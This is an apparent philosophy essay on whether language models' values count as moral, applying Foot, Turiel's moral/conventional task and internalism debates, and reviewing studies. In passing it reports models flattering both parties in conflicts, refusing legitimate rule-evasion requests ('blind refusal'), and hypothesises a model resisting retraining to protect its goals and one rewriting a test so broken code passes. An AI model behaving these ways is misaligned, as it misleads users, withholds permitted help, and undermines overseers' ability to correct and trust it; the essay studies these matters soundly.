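Birch (2018), in *The Difference Between the Scope of a Norm and Its Apparent Source*, distinguishes whom a norm applies to from where it seems to come from. A monk may experience the rule of his order as a command from God and still think that it binds only monks. A humanist may think people invented the standard of honesty and still expect everyone to follow it. Birch argues that the evolutionary advantages Stanford describes come from a norm's wide scope. That seems right for the hunter, who avoids bad partners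 because he expects them to share, wherever he thinks that expectation comes from.

The distinction between scope and source also matters for language models, which often refer to rules as if they came from outside. A model may decline a request on the grounds that its guidelines don't allow it to help. That rule has an external source but a very narrow scope, since it covers only what the model may do, and the user could reasonably conclude that someone else is free to help. A refusal on the grounds that nobody should help, because a third person would get hurt, would have a wider scope. A researcher who counted references to outside rules would be measuring apparent source, but inescapability depends on whether the judgement extends to people who don't share the model's aims.

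### Binding others and being hard to argue with

"Inescapable" can also mean that a trained model cannot easily abandon its judgement, so that it gives the same verdict every time, even if a user pleads, argues or insults it. Developers have good reasons to care about this, but Kant and Foot were discussing a different criterion.

Ventham comes close to this other meaning when she defends her view that obligations depend on desires. She describes Bren, who ought to go to a protest but would rather stay at home. Bren can't switch off her desire to help others just because it has become inconvenient, so the moral requirement still applies to her. This convincingly describes a conscience, but it doesn't show that the requirement applies to someone who never had the desire. A smoker's craving may be even harder to shake than Bren's wish to help, but it doesn't create a moral obligation.

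It may be impossible, for instance, to argue Anna out of her dislike of pistachio. A suggestible juror may think that a defendant did something dreadful, then hear a good speech from the defence and decide that he did nothing wrong. Both verdicts are moral judgements, and while she holds each one she takes it to apply whatever the defendant wanted. Similarly, a model might refuse to swear however often a user asks, without implying that the user shouldn't swear. Another might condemn a theft in terms that apply to any thief, then back down as soon as the user objects.

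Firmness still has some value as evidence. If a model reversed its verdict whenever a user expressed displeasure, it would be doubtful whether it had a judgement to classify, for much the same reason that cyclic choices raise that doubt. More interesting is what it takes to change the verdict. Suppose a model says that it was wrong of a man to take his neighbour's bicycle, and the user responds in one of four ways:

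- "The neighbour had lent it to him." This is a relevant fact, and the model ought to change its verdict.
- "I disagree." This gives the model almost nothing to go on, and if it gives way it is probably just being agreeable.
- "I'm an anarchist." This might lead the model to choose different arguments, but it doesn't alter what happened to the bicycle.
- "He really wanted it, and he has no objection to stealing." If the model now says that the act was fine, it is treating its earlier verdict as something that depended on the thief's wishes.

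Only the last reply bears directly on inescapability. An experiment that pooled all four replies would produce an uninterpretable rate of changed verdicts, because changing the verdict is sensible after the reply about the loan but is strong evidence against inescapability after the reply about the thief's wishes. Whether the verdict would also hold after a developer gave permission or trained the system further is a separate question.

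### A test with the wish removed

A direct test would describe an act, vary whether the agent has any wish to avoid it, and ask whether the act is acceptable. Most people would presumably answer along these lines:

| What the agent is about to do | He wishes to avoid it | He has no wish to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Order pistachio ice cream | He should order something else | Fine |
| Board a train that doesn't go to his home town | He should take another | Fine |
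| Answer a formal invitation in the wrong form | He should rewrite it | Still bad form |
| Set traps to kill stray cats | He should stop | Still wrong |

The result for each act *x* can be expressed as a drop:

*D*(*x*) = *P*(avoid *x* | wish) − *P*(avoid *x* | no wish)

where *P* is the share of trials in which the model says that the agent should avoid the act. If a model advises Ben against pistachio in 95% of trials when he dislikes it and in 5% when he doesn't, the drop is 90 percentage points. If it objects to the cat traps in 99% of trials with the wish and 97% without it, the drop is two points. A small drop means nothing by itself, because a model that never objects to an act will also show none. The model has to keep objecting when the wish is gone.

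The table includes etiquette because Foot pointed out that its rules, too, apply whatever one wants. A model that treats requirements as most people do should keep objecting to the badly answered invitation as well as to the traps. Without the etiquette row, one might mistake a general grasp of rules for a grasp of morality.

The wording must vary what the agent wants, not what the person acted on wants. Whether it is wrong to punch someone often depends on whether he has agreed to a boxing match, and a model that changes its verdict for that reason is responding to consent. The description of the agent's indifference must also not suggest that he is ill. If he seems unable to understand what he is doing, the model may excuse him without approving of the act.

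Ice cream and cat traps differ in other ways too, so a model could give the expected answers just by detecting that only the traps involve dead animals. A better test holds the act fixed. Two vegetarians refuse a steak, one because she finds meat disgusting and the other because she thinks eating it is wrong. The researcher can ask the model what each would say about a guest who loves steak and has no qualms about eating it. A model that can recognize inescapability should answer that only the woman who thinks eating meat is wrong has a complaint against him.

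This would show only that the model can recognise an inescapable requirement in someone else's thinking. To learn whether it makes such judgements itself, the researcher would have to return to acts that the model itself condemns, preferably unusual ones, because it could repeat published answers about well-known examples. Models have almost certainly been trained on discussions of Foot's paper.

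Asking a model outright whether it considers its values binding on everyone would not be enough. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked each model seven questions about how it handles moral matters, but cautions that models may describe themselves in socially desirable ways. It is also unclear which answer would count as desirable here. One developer may reward a model for sounding principled and another for sounding tolerant, and their models could then give opposite answers to the general question while treating the man with the cat traps the same way.

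### What researchers have measured so far

No published study seems to run this test on language models or to measure how far they treat moral claims as objective. Psychologists have been measuring how far people do so for nearly two decades. In 2008, Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave people several kinds of statements, told them that someone else disagreed, and asked whether the other person must be mistaken or whether it was possible that neither was. People treated ethical statements as almost as objective as factual ones and much more objective than statements about conventions or taste. But their answers varied widely among ethical statements. They were far more likely to think the other person mistaken for defending shooting into a crowd than for disagreeing with them about abortion.

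Repeating this with models would be useful and take little effort, but it would measure objectivity, which is not quite the same as inescapability. It is an objective fact that the Earth orbits the Sun, but that fact doesn't require anyone to do anything. A relativist, meanwhile, may think that a society's code binds all its members, whatever they want, and that two societies with different codes can disagree without either being mistaken. She would look like a subjectivist in Goodwin and Darley's experiment, but she would still say that the man with the cat traps was doing wrong.

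The nearest evidence about models comes from their internal activity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model short descriptions of moral violations, such as violations of care or fairness, and of breaches of ordinary social norms, written in a matching format. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each description and averaged it within each group. Subtracting the average for social norms from the average for care, for example, gives a direction in the model's internal space that points from breaches of social norms towards violations of care. Adding such directions to the model's activity while it ran shifted its moral answers in predictable ways. The underlying structure was already present after pretraining, and later training altered parts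 of it.

Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that models are not just parroting moral language, and it does suggest that models distinguish cruelty from bad manners by more than vocabulary. But cruelty and bad manners differ in subject as well as in status, and the direction might encode only that someone gets hurt. A test based on the two vegetarians could help. Researchers could derive a direction from the contrast between disgust at meat and moral objection to meat, then check whether it also separates a dislike of the feel of fur from a moral objection to wearing it. If it did, that would be much better evidence that the model represents the difference between a taste and a requirement.

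There is more evidence about how easily models change their moral answers, though little of it isolates the effect of the agent's wishes. The best-known early result is from Gabriel Simmons's *Moral Mimicry* (2022), which found that when a prompt contained a liberal or conservative identity, the models of the day produced moral justifications to match. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing of language models, groups this finding with later reports of low moral consistency and of gaps between the principles models state and their judgements about cases.

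Simmons's result concerns justifications, which people also adapt to their audience. Someone who wants her conservative uncle and her liberal friends to give to a food bank may talk to him about duty to the community and to them about equality, without having changed her mind about the food bank. A political identity in a prompt can also work as an instruction to write in a certain voice. Though neither possibility makes the models' behaviour admirable, both are consistent with the models having a verdict.

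A 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, *ELEPHANT*, is harder to dismiss because it looks at the models' verdicts. *ELEPHANT* presented 11 models with moral conflicts, first from one party's side and then from the other's. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person he had wronged that they had done nothing wrong. Many of these answers were probably flattery, so they don't necessarily show that the models thought the act was acceptable because the wrongdoer wanted to do it. A model that flatters both parties may have a sound view of the act and fail to express it, or it may have no view at all. A further test could have a third person with no stake in the conflict tell the wrongdoer's story and mention that he has no regrets. If the model then condemns the act, its earlier approval was flattery of the person asking.

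## Whether the values hold when an authority permits the act

A judgement that an act is wrong can still depend on what a rule-maker permits, even if it doesn't depend on what the wrongdoer wants. If Anna's club abolished its dress code, breaking the code would no longer be wrong, but cruelty would still be wrong even if the club allowed it. A wrong is authority-independent if it stays wrong when a rule-maker permits it. Psychologists have had a test for judgements of this kind since the 1970s.

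### Turiel's questions

Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, devised the test to challenge his teacher, Lawrence Kohlberg. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kohlberg believed children younger than about six understand wrong behaviour as little more than what adults punish. Turiel thought children that young already distinguish moral rules from conventions.

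In his moral/conventional task, an experimenter tells a child about somebody who breaks a rule, for instance by hitting a classmate or by wearing pyjamas to school. The experimenter then asks questions along these lines:

1. Was it wrong?
2. What if the teacher said that this school had no rule against it? Would it be all right then?
3. Would it be all right at a school in another country, or long ago?
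4. Why was it wrong?

By age four, most children say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it, and wrong at other schools too, because it hurts. They say that wearing pyjamas to school is wrong only where a rule forbids it, and they explain the rule by custom, good order or the threat of punishment. Turiel classified a judgement as moral if the child held it regardless of what authorities allowed and extended it to other places and times. Later researchers found the same answers in many countries and among autistic children.

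Turiel took the idea from philosophers, among them Alan Gewirth, who wrote that people cannot escape a moral obligation by appealing to their own desires or to the practices of an institution. Gewirth's formula covers both inescapability and authority-independence, but a rule can have the first without the second. Foot's rule about answering invitations applies even to people who don't care about it, but it would no longer apply if polite society gave it up.

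As the Encyclopedia points out, Turiel never argued that these features are what make a judgement moral. He picked them from a list that philosophers were still disputing. Other writers have since defended his choice. Chemists worked out what gold is by finding what the obvious samples had in common, and psychologists might similarly find a cluster of features that obvious moral judgements share and other judgements lack. This defence works only if the features reliably occur together.

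People sometimes judge an act wrong even when an authority permits it, without judging it wrong everywhere. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked American college students about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. They said this would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it, but they did not extend the judgement to other places. When other researchers repeated the experiment, 71% of participants thought the spitting affected the other guests badly, so it may not have been the harmless breach of manners Nichols intended. In a study by Larry Nucci and Turiel himself, Orthodox Jewish children thought no authority could change some religious rules, but they did not apply those rules to everyone.

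### Harm that the rules allow

Almost all the harmful acts in this research were ones that children commit, such as pulling hair or pushing someone off a swing. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, tried adult ones on 1,635 people over the internet. Each participant read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK in each. In one story, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. The law and her principal forbid spanking in one version and allow it in the other. Six of the nine stories varied permission in this way, and permission made a difference in all six:

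| Act | Said it was OK when forbidden | Said it was OK when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5% | 44% |
| Abusing commandos in a mock interrogation | 9% | 58% |
| Whipping | 6% | 22% |
| Abusing a prisoner | 1% | 15% |
| Pulling hair | 4% | 14% |
| Hitting | 14% | 52% |

Everyone saw both versions of a story, so at least 39% of those who read about the teacher must have objected to the spanking when it was banned and accepted it when it was not.

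Some of them may have objected only because the teacher broke the law and disobeyed her principal, so they had no objection once the ban was gone. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza therefore repeated part of the study in *The morality of harm* (2009) and took people's explanations into account. They concluded that people mostly treat a harmful act as authority-independent when they think it involves injustice or violates somebody's rights.

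Stich, Fessler and Kelly, in *On the Morality of Harm*, replied that some rights depend on authorities too. When they wrote, fifteen-year-olds in New Zealand had the right to a driving licence, and parliament could have taken that right away. If Sousa and colleagues mean only universal and inalienable rights, their finding is that people who think nobody can suspend a right also say that an official cannot suspend it. This would show that people are consistent, but it would not show much about harm. Stich and colleagues add that some people in the new data also changed their verdict. When an authority allowed whipping, 3% of participants in the smaller replication switched from objecting to accepting, compared with 17.5% in the original study.

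Stich and colleagues are right that people may stop objecting to a harmful act once an authority permits it. Sousa and colleagues' explanation still makes the task more useful for classifying values. Permission should remove an objection that rests on the ban, but not one that rests on what happened to the victim. Asking about permission can therefore help show why somebody objects, even if it cannot sort acts into moral and conventional ones.

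An authority's approval can also weaken an objection without removing it. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues read stories about theft, wife-beating, rape and other serious wrongs to 237 adults, including Fijian villagers, Amazonian horticulturalists and Californians. The participants rated how bad each act was, then rated it again as if a local authority figure had called it "not bad". Approval made the ratings significantly milder in four of the seven societies, and the other three showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. Rating a rape "bad" rather than "extremely bad" is disturbing, but a person who does so still thinks the act is wrong. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports a similar softening in Seoul and Los Angeles.

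Permission seems to matter when an act has some reason in favour of it. In *Authority dependence and judgments of utilitarian harm* (Piazza, Sousa and Holbrook, 2013), participants judged the physical abuse of a prisoner whose information might prevent terrorist attacks. Whether the military prohibited or prescribed the abuse significantly influenced their judgements.

The Encyclopedia concludes that the natural-kind defence is "very much an open question" and urges philosophers to be very cautious about using the task to decide who can make moral judgements. For example, several philosophers inferred that psychopaths make no real moral judgements after a 1995 study of ten psychopathic offenders found that they did not distinguish moral from conventional wrongs. But a 2012 study of 109 offenders, which used a modified version of the task, found no relation between psychopathy and performance.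 Anyone who runs the task on a language model should expect similar problems. A model that changed its verdict on spanking 39% of the time would be behaving much as Kelly and colleagues' participants did.

### Asking a model about its developer's rules

Kohlberg was mistaken in thinking that young children judge acts wrong only because authorities forbid or punish them, but this could be true of a language model. A developer decides what the model should refuse, rewards it for refusing and penalises it for helping. When the model later calls an act wrong, the word may mean only that the developer disapproves. Humans also learn many of their values from parents and teachers, but no parent has written down nearly all of a child's rules and adjusted the child's brain until the child followed them.

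A judgement learned from an authority doesn't have to keep depending on that authority. Stich describes a psychological mechanism by which people learn whatever rules their culture enforces and come to want to follow them for their own sake. If an official announces that such a rule no longer exists, people still want to follow it and to punish those who don't, so they tell the experimenter that breaking it would still be wrong. A model might likewise learn a rule from its developer and keep condemning breaches of it after the developer abandons the rule. That would leave open whether the value is the model's own.

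But Stich's mechanism learns rules about food and burial as readily as rules about killing. If he is right, someone who still condemns an act after an authority permits it may be showing only how thoroughly they have learned the rule. A model trained heavily enough against bulleted lists might condemn them even after its developer permitted them.

Turiel's task is easy to adapt. Suppose a model's developer has given it two rules, one against helping people track others in secret and one against bulleted lists. A man asks the model how to hide a tracker in his ex-wife's car, and a woman asks it to explain how to repot a plant. A researcher could put these questions to the model and compare its answers with those in the table, which are what we would expect if it regarded only the rule about tracking as moral:

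| Question | Helping the man hide the tracker | Explaining repotting in a bulleted list |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be wrong? | Yes | Yes, while the rule stands |
| Suppose your developer removed the rule. Would it now be acceptable? | No | Yes |
| Would it be acceptable for another company's model that never had the rule? | No | Yes |
| Why? | The woman has not agreed, and he could use it to stalk her | The developer asked for plain paragraphs |

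If the model said that helping the man would become acceptable with permission, it would be treating his ex-wife's safety as something that depends on permission, like page layout. If it said that bulleted lists would still be wrong after the rule against them was removed, it would either be treating layout as a moral matter, as most people treat stalking, or have failed to notice that the rule was gone.

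The researcher should ask separately whether the rules allow the tracker and whether installing it is right, because "acceptable" can mean either. A model could truthfully say that the developer now allows the tracker while thinking that nobody should install it. The researcher should also say why the developer removed the rule about tracking, because a model could treat the removal as evidence about whether tracking is wrong. If a hospital's ethics committee approved a procedure that a nurse had thought wrong, she might reasonably wonder whether the committee knew something she didn't. It would therefore help to specify that the developer removed the rule because a rival without such a rule was winning customers.

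A model may also have learned that "it would still be wrong" is the answer people like to hear. Observing what it does after receiving permission would help, though a refusal might show only that it doubts the permission is real. To test Stich's worry, researchers could train a model on two invented rules, one that protects people and one that is arbitrary, with the same number of examples and equal rewards for each. They could then train it further on documents announcing that both rules had lapsed. If the model still objected to breaches of the protective rule but not of the arbitrary one, the strength of the training would not explain the difference.

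### The nearest evidence on language models

No published study seems to have given a language model Turiel's task with its question about permission. The main morality tests in *Large Language Model Psychometrics* come from Moral Foundations Theory and Kohlberg's work, not Turiel's. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) uses similar materials to Turiel's. It had people rate a computer's verdicts on moral and conventional transgressions, but did not test whether the computer would change those verdicts if an authority allowed the act.

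*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) tested whether models can identify when someone may break a rule, such as a camp's ban on cannonballing into the pool. Answering well requires considering the rule's purpose, which someone who merely deferred to the camp would not do. But a child could fully understand the purpose of the pool rule and still think the camp was free to abolish it.

Models talk as though they look beyond authority. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, 2026) used Kohlberg's stages of moral development to classify more than 600 answers that 13 models gave to six classic dilemmas. The answers overwhelmingly belonged to stages five and six, which appeal to rights and principles that can justify breaking a law. Most human adults reason at stage four, which appeals to law and social order. But some models chose actions that did not match their reasoning, and appeals to universal principles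 are easy to imitate, so the answers are weak evidence about what a model's verdict depends on.

By contrast, models seem to defer to commands given inside a story. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes scenarios such as a military order to stand down while civilians are in danger. Changing the circumstances shifted people's verdicts a great deal but barely affected the models' verdicts, which stayed with the stated rule. The paper suggests that this happens because models are trained to follow instructions. That is plausible, but a verdict can also stay the same because the model failed to recognize why the change mattered.

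### Blind refusal

The most extensive evidence of deference comes from requests for help with breaking rules. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a 2026 essay for the Cosmos Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar describes models as willing to side with almost any authority, however unjust or absurd its rules. He bases this on a study, *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), which uses the term for refusing to help someone break a rule, whether or not the rule deserves obedience.

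Pattison and colleagues had a language model write 1,290 requests for help getting around rules made by governments, landlords, schools, families and other authorities. In some, a just authority was applying a fair rule fairly. In the rest, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule itself was bad, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had an excellent reason to break it. One request came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. The researchers filtered out cases where a reasonable person might defend the rule, sent the others to 18 model configurations from seven families, and had GPT-5.4 classify the responses.

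The models refused 75.4% of the requests to get around rules that didn't deserve obedience, counting as refusals sympathetic answers that left the user no better off. They helped with the other 24.6%, but with only 4.2% of the requests about fair rules, so they distinguished somewhat between the two. Grok 4 helped most often, with 58% of the requests about undeserving rules, but it also helped with 33.5% of those about fair ones. The GPT-5.4 models helped with about 8% to 11% of the requests about undeserving rules. Lazar singles out Claude and Gemini as better at telling the two kinds of rule apart.

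The study's filter classified 57.4% of the requests about undeserving rules as calling for potentially dangerous knowledge, such as how to get past a security system, which complicates Lazar's claim in the essay that helping would not have harmed anyone. The remaining requests are better evidence. The models still refused 59.6% of them, but were much more sensitive to the quality of the rule in these cases, with a gap of 33 percentage points between undeserving and fair rules.

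According to the GPT-5.4 judge, the models considered whether the rule deserved obedience in 57.5% of the cases where it did not deserve it. This figure is probably too high, because human reviewers found that the judge credited models with such reasoning too readily. Pattison and colleagues infer that models can often recognise a bad rule and still refuse. However, a model that considers whether a rule deserves obedience may still reach the wrong answer.

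A refusal to help does not show whether a model thinks the act is wrong. The model may think the journalist would be wrong to evade the censor, which would be strangely deferential, or it may think the journalist would be right but that its own developer doesn't want it to assist rule-breakers. It may also doubt the story, since it has only the user's account. To help separate these explanations, a researcher could ask the model whether the journalist would be acting wrongly, and whether that would change if the government lifted the ban.

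Even complete deference to prohibitions would not settle Turiel's question. A man might obey every parking regulation and petty rule at work and still believe that torture would be wrong if the government legalised it. His obedience shows that he thinks authorities can make harmless acts wrong, but not that he thinks they can make cruel acts right. Authority-independence requires rejecting the second belief, which blind refusal does not concern.

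Lazar blames the final stage of training, where he suspects that teaching a model to obey the rules that apply to it also teaches it to enforce rules on its users. The differences between model families fit this explanation, but the study compared only finished models, so it cannot show which part of training caused those differences.

### What developers tell their models about ethics

Anthropic addresses the worry about deference in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. It says that it uses words such as "ethical" in their ordinary sense. It also considers training a model to care only about conforming to an outside source, such as a company or a document. Such a model might refuse to help build biological weapons merely because its developer had told it to refuse. Anthropic decided against this approach, partly because a model that stopped deferring would have no other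 ethical values to guide it.

Anthropic wants Claude's judgements to be authority-independent, but that doesn't guarantee that they are. The honesty standard in Claude's constitution would make a good test. As The Decoder notes, Anthropic asks Claude to meet standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those people normally expect of each other. Most people see nothing wrong with telling a friend that they love a disappointing present, but Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies. If Anthropic lowered the standard, Claude might say that white lies had become acceptable but that defrauding a pensioner had not. It would then be treating the extra strictness as a rule of its job and the ban on fraud as a moral requirement.

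OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions from late 2025, puts more emphasis on who may give a model instructions. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. OpenAI also forbids its models to adopt goals beyond those their instructions imply, and the forbidden goals include enforcing morality, for example by whistleblowing. Lazar thinks the document deliberately turns models into "toadies". It restricts what a model may do about a wrong, but a model could follow it and still judge that the act would be wrong even if OpenAI approved of it. Similarly, court interpreters must translate lies faithfully but can still think lying is wrong.

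### Can a model accept correction on moral grounds?

Both companies want to be able to correct their models. Anthropic tells Claude that it may object to requests and refuse them, even Anthropic's own. But Claude must not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape to stop Anthropic from retraining it or shutting it down. For now, Anthropic wants this restraint to take priority over Claude's other ethical judgements. Suppose a model thinks it wrong to help the man track his ex-wife, and its developer decides to retrain it to help. If the model accepts the retraining, does it still regard the act as wrong whatever its developer says?

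One answer is that it can, because whether an act is wrong and who should have the final say over a model's training are separate questions. A doctor may stop giving a trial drug when the ethics board halts the trial, even though she is still convinced that the drug is saving lives. She accepts that doctors in her position are sometimes mistaken, and that trials are safer if someone else can stop them. Training may similarly have given a model bad values that neither it nor its developer has noticed. A model could accept correction for that reason and still maintain that tracking the woman is wrong.

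The opposite answer is that the model, unlike the doctor, gives up its judgement and not just a course of action. After retraining, it will help the man and no longer judge that doing so is wrong. Someone who promised to adopt whatever moral opinions her employer chose would not seem to take her present opinions very seriously, even if she defended them well until they changed.

The first answer is right about the model's present judgement. A model can think that permission would not make an act right without also thinking that it should prevent anyone from changing its mind. The second answer does show that accepting every such change would be hard to reconcile with caring about the victim. Anthropic's position falls between the two, and resembles that of a conscientious objector who refuses to fight but does not break out of prison.

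Resisting correction wouldn't prove that a model's values were independent of authority either. Suppose a model expected its answers during training to shape its later values, and chose answers that would protect the goals it believed its developer wanted. It would be resisting further training out of loyalty to the developer, not because it had judged for itself that an act was wrong.

Turiel's question would be more informative if it were asked about accepting correction itself. The developer could tell the model that it was now free to resist retraining. A model that had accepted correction only because of the rule should then say that resistance had become acceptable, whereas one that had accepted it because its values might contain undetected errors should point out that the announcement had not removed any errors.

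## Action-guiding authority: giving reasons and moving the agent to act

Anna's neighbour, who hurts people for fun, might accept that he is violating a standard that applies to him regardless of what he wants or what any authority permits, and still ask why he should care. Many philosophers think this question has an answer for moral judgements, unlike other judgements, because moral judgements guide action.

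"Guiding action" can mean two things. One is practical authority, where the wrongness of cruelty gives the person being judged, such as a cruel neighbour, a reason to stop even if stopping would satisfy none of his desires. The other is motivational internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong is at least somewhat motivated to avoid it.

Philosophers long ran together the claim that morality gives people reasons to act and the claim that moral judgements move them to act. Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, notes that writers seldom distinguished the two sharply when J. L. Mackie published *Ethics* in 1977, and that some commentators still take Mackie to have been writing about motivation. The claims are different, because a torturer could have an excellent reason to stop and no inclination to do so. They also call for different evidence about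 a language model. Its statements about people's reasons bear on authority, while its behaviour after making a judgement bears on motivation.

### The argument that nothing has such authority

Mackie and Joyce are error theorists. They think moral statements are meant to describe facts, as statements about witches are, but that those facts don't exist. Their argument has two premises: moral judgements presuppose that morality has authority over people regardless of their desires, and nothing has such authority.

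Mackie accepted that things can be good or bad by some standard. A dive can be objectively good by the rules of diving, but those rules give a diver a reason to point her toes only if she cares about her score. According to Joyce, people have a reason to do something only if they would want themselves to do it after thinking more clearly and knowing more. He argues that what they would want then still depends on the desires and dispositions they actually have. On this view, someone who would still enjoy cruelty after any amount of clear thinking has no reason to stop. Calling his cruelty wrong implies that he does have a reason, so Joyce concludes that the judgement is untrue.

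Most of Joyce's opponents reply that some reasons don't depend on desires, which Joyce has called their only hope. Finlay agrees with Joyce that reasons depend on desires, but denies that moral judgements presuppose the authority that Joyce says is missing.

### Finlay's reply

Finlay thinks "ought" always relates an act to some end or standard, which speakers usually leave unstated. Suppose the end is general human wellbeing. The neighbour's cruelty damages wellbeing regardless of what he wants, so the judgement that he is doing wrong is true and applies to him. But it gives him a reason to stop only if he cares about that end or about something else that stopping would serve.

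People who condemn cruelty don't sound as if they are relating it to an end. Finlay answers that people who say a ship is moving don't sound as if they are relating it to the sea either. Many people once believed in absolute motion, but they were still right that ships moved. Before Lavoisier, nearly everyone thought water was an element, and they were still right that there was water in the well. A false belief about something doesn't automatically become part of what the word for it means, even if everybody holds it.

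Joyce says people believed in absolute motion because they hadn't thought much about the alternative. He thinks morality is different, because people have always known that values might be relative and have overwhelmingly denied that moral values are. Finlay thinks this overstates the agreement, since relativism is common among undergraduates and has had intelligent defenders throughout history. He adds that speakers have a motive to make their moral claims sound absolute, because this makes the claims more persuasive.

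Joyce also imagines a judge at Nuremberg who begins his condemnation of the Nazis with "According to our standards". Finlay (2010), in *Errors upon Errors*, agrees that this would be scandalous. He explains that by leaving an end unstated, a speaker can demand that everyone respect it, and the judge's preface withdraws that demand. A judge who condemned the Nazis for what they did to human wellbeing would not be talking about his own attitudes. Finlay allows that some people, perhaps especially at Nuremberg, want morality to have more authority than it has. He denies only that a judgement must claim such authority to count as moral.

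Finlay's account is convincing for ordinary cases, and it explains why moral claims sound much more insistent than advice. But people can demand respect for almost any end, including a snob's views on brown shoes. If Finlay is right, something other than authority must distinguish moral judgements from the snob's demands.

The dispute has limited bearing on language models, because Joyce requires only that a person making a moral judgement claims authority for it, and Finlay doesn't require even that. On either view, a model's values could count as moral even if they give no one a real reason to act.

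### Asking a model about reasons

The advice people give can show whether they treat a requirement as having authority. Joyce compared eating messily in private with committing a murder, but only the murder has a victim. A researcher could avoid this difference by keeping the act fixed and varying how strongly the person wants to do it. Suppose a guest would slightly prefer not to wear a tie, or finds ties uncomfortable, or hates them so much that wearing one would ruin his evening. At some point, most advisers would tell him to leave it off. Now suppose a man would quite like to cheat his business partner, or would enjoy it a great deal, or has dreamed of it for years. Someone who thinks that moral requirements have authority will not tell him to go ahead, however strong his desire is.

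The researcher should specify that the man will never be caught or feel regret, so that the model can't appeal to his interests. The researcher could then ask the model whether the partner's loss gives the man any reason to hold back.

A model might answer that cheating would be wrong but that this particular man has no reason to avoid it. Foot held roughly this view in 1972, and it is compatible with Finlay's view, so giving this answer should not disqualify a model, just as holding Ventham's view of obligation should not. The answer might reflect only the model's theory of reasons, learned from philosophical writing. If the model claims authority for its moral verdicts but not for its verdicts about ties, that is some evidence that it distinguishes the two as most people do.

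### Being moved by one's own judgement

*Ethical Judgment and Motivation* (Faraci and McPherson, 2017) introduces internalism with an example from the philosopher Michael Smith. Two friends are waiting for a charity collector to knock, and one persuades the other that he ought to give. When the knock comes, we expect the persuaded friend to reach for his wallet. If he doesn't, we look for an explanation, such as a change of mind or weakness of will. If he had concluded only that giving would be good etiquette, we would not be puzzled if he didn't give.

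Faraci and McPherson call the strongest common version of the view Simple Internalism. It holds that, necessarily, anyone who judges that they ought to do something is motivated to some extent to do it, though not always enough to act on it. Externalists deny any necessary connection between judgement and motivation, though they can agree that people who make such judgements usually care about acting on them.

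Faraci and McPherson discuss judgements about what one ought to do all things considered, and warn that moral judgements may work differently. Someone might think that morality requires him to give his money away but that, on balance, he ought to keep it. Their version also covers only judgements about oneself, such as "I ought to give", which is much more closely tied to action than "he ought to give".

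Motivation need not involve a feeling. Faraci and McPherson borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The shopper puts butter in the cart because it is on his list, while the detective writes down butter because it is in the cart. Many philosophers think desires work like the shopper's list and beliefs like the detective's. By this standard, an internal state that led a language model to leave a test result unaltered could be a motive, whether or not the model felt anything.

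Some philosophers think moral judgements are themselves emotional. Jesse Prinz argues for this on the grounds that moral thinking goes along with heightened emotion, that provoking emotions can change moral judgements, and that people with emotional deficits have corresponding deficits in moral judgement. If Prinz is right, a model without emotions makes no moral judgements, however well it behaves. But his evidence comes from humans, so it can't easily rule out that a different kind of mind could make moral judgements in another way.

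A single possible case of judgement without motivation would refute Simple Internalism. Severe depression seems to provide one, since a depressed woman may be certain that she ought to phone her mother and feel no pull to do it. Internalists can reply that the pull exists but is too faint for her to notice, which saves the theory but makes it hard to test. Another possibility is that depression masks the motive, as a padded box masks a vase's fragility. The vase is still fragile, but it doesn't break when dropped. If moral motives can be masked completely, Simple Internalism is false, but a weaker connection between judgement and motivation may survive.

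### Psychopaths

Psychopaths are the best-known candidates for people who make moral judgements without caring about them. An externalist can say that a psychopath knows fraud is wrong and commits it anyway. Many internalists reply that he isn't making a moral judgement. Hare pointed out that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas, to report what others think. A traveller might write that "justice" in some town involves public beatings, without thinking the beatings are just. Similarly, a psychopath who calls fraud wrong may mean only that other people call it wrong.

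The dispute risks becoming circular, because each side can use its own theory to decide whether the psychopath's moral judgement is real. In *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar tries to avoid this by treating moral judgement as a natural kind, which scientists can investigate without first settling whether it must motivate. He concludes that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent, so they are not the counterexample that externalists want. However, he also thinks internalism has trouble explaining their impairments.

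Kumar's conclusion fits the mixed results on whether psychopaths distinguish moral wrongs from conventional ones. It also allows for a language model that has part of the capacity. For instance, a model might recognise that permission doesn't excuse cruelty, but this recognition might have little effect on what it does.

### When a model acts against what it has said

Suppose a model says that faking test results is wrong. Later, it can't get a program to work, so it rewrites the test to make the broken program pass.

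An internalist might say that the model had some motive to leave the test alone but a stronger one to finish the task. Alternatively, the model might never have judged faking to be wrong, and only reported what people call wrong. That second explanation is more plausible for a language model than for most people, because developers first train models to predict how people write. An externalist can say that the model made a real moral judgement and was indifferent to it. Someone who believes in masked motives would ask how the model normally behaves and whether something unusual about the task interfered.

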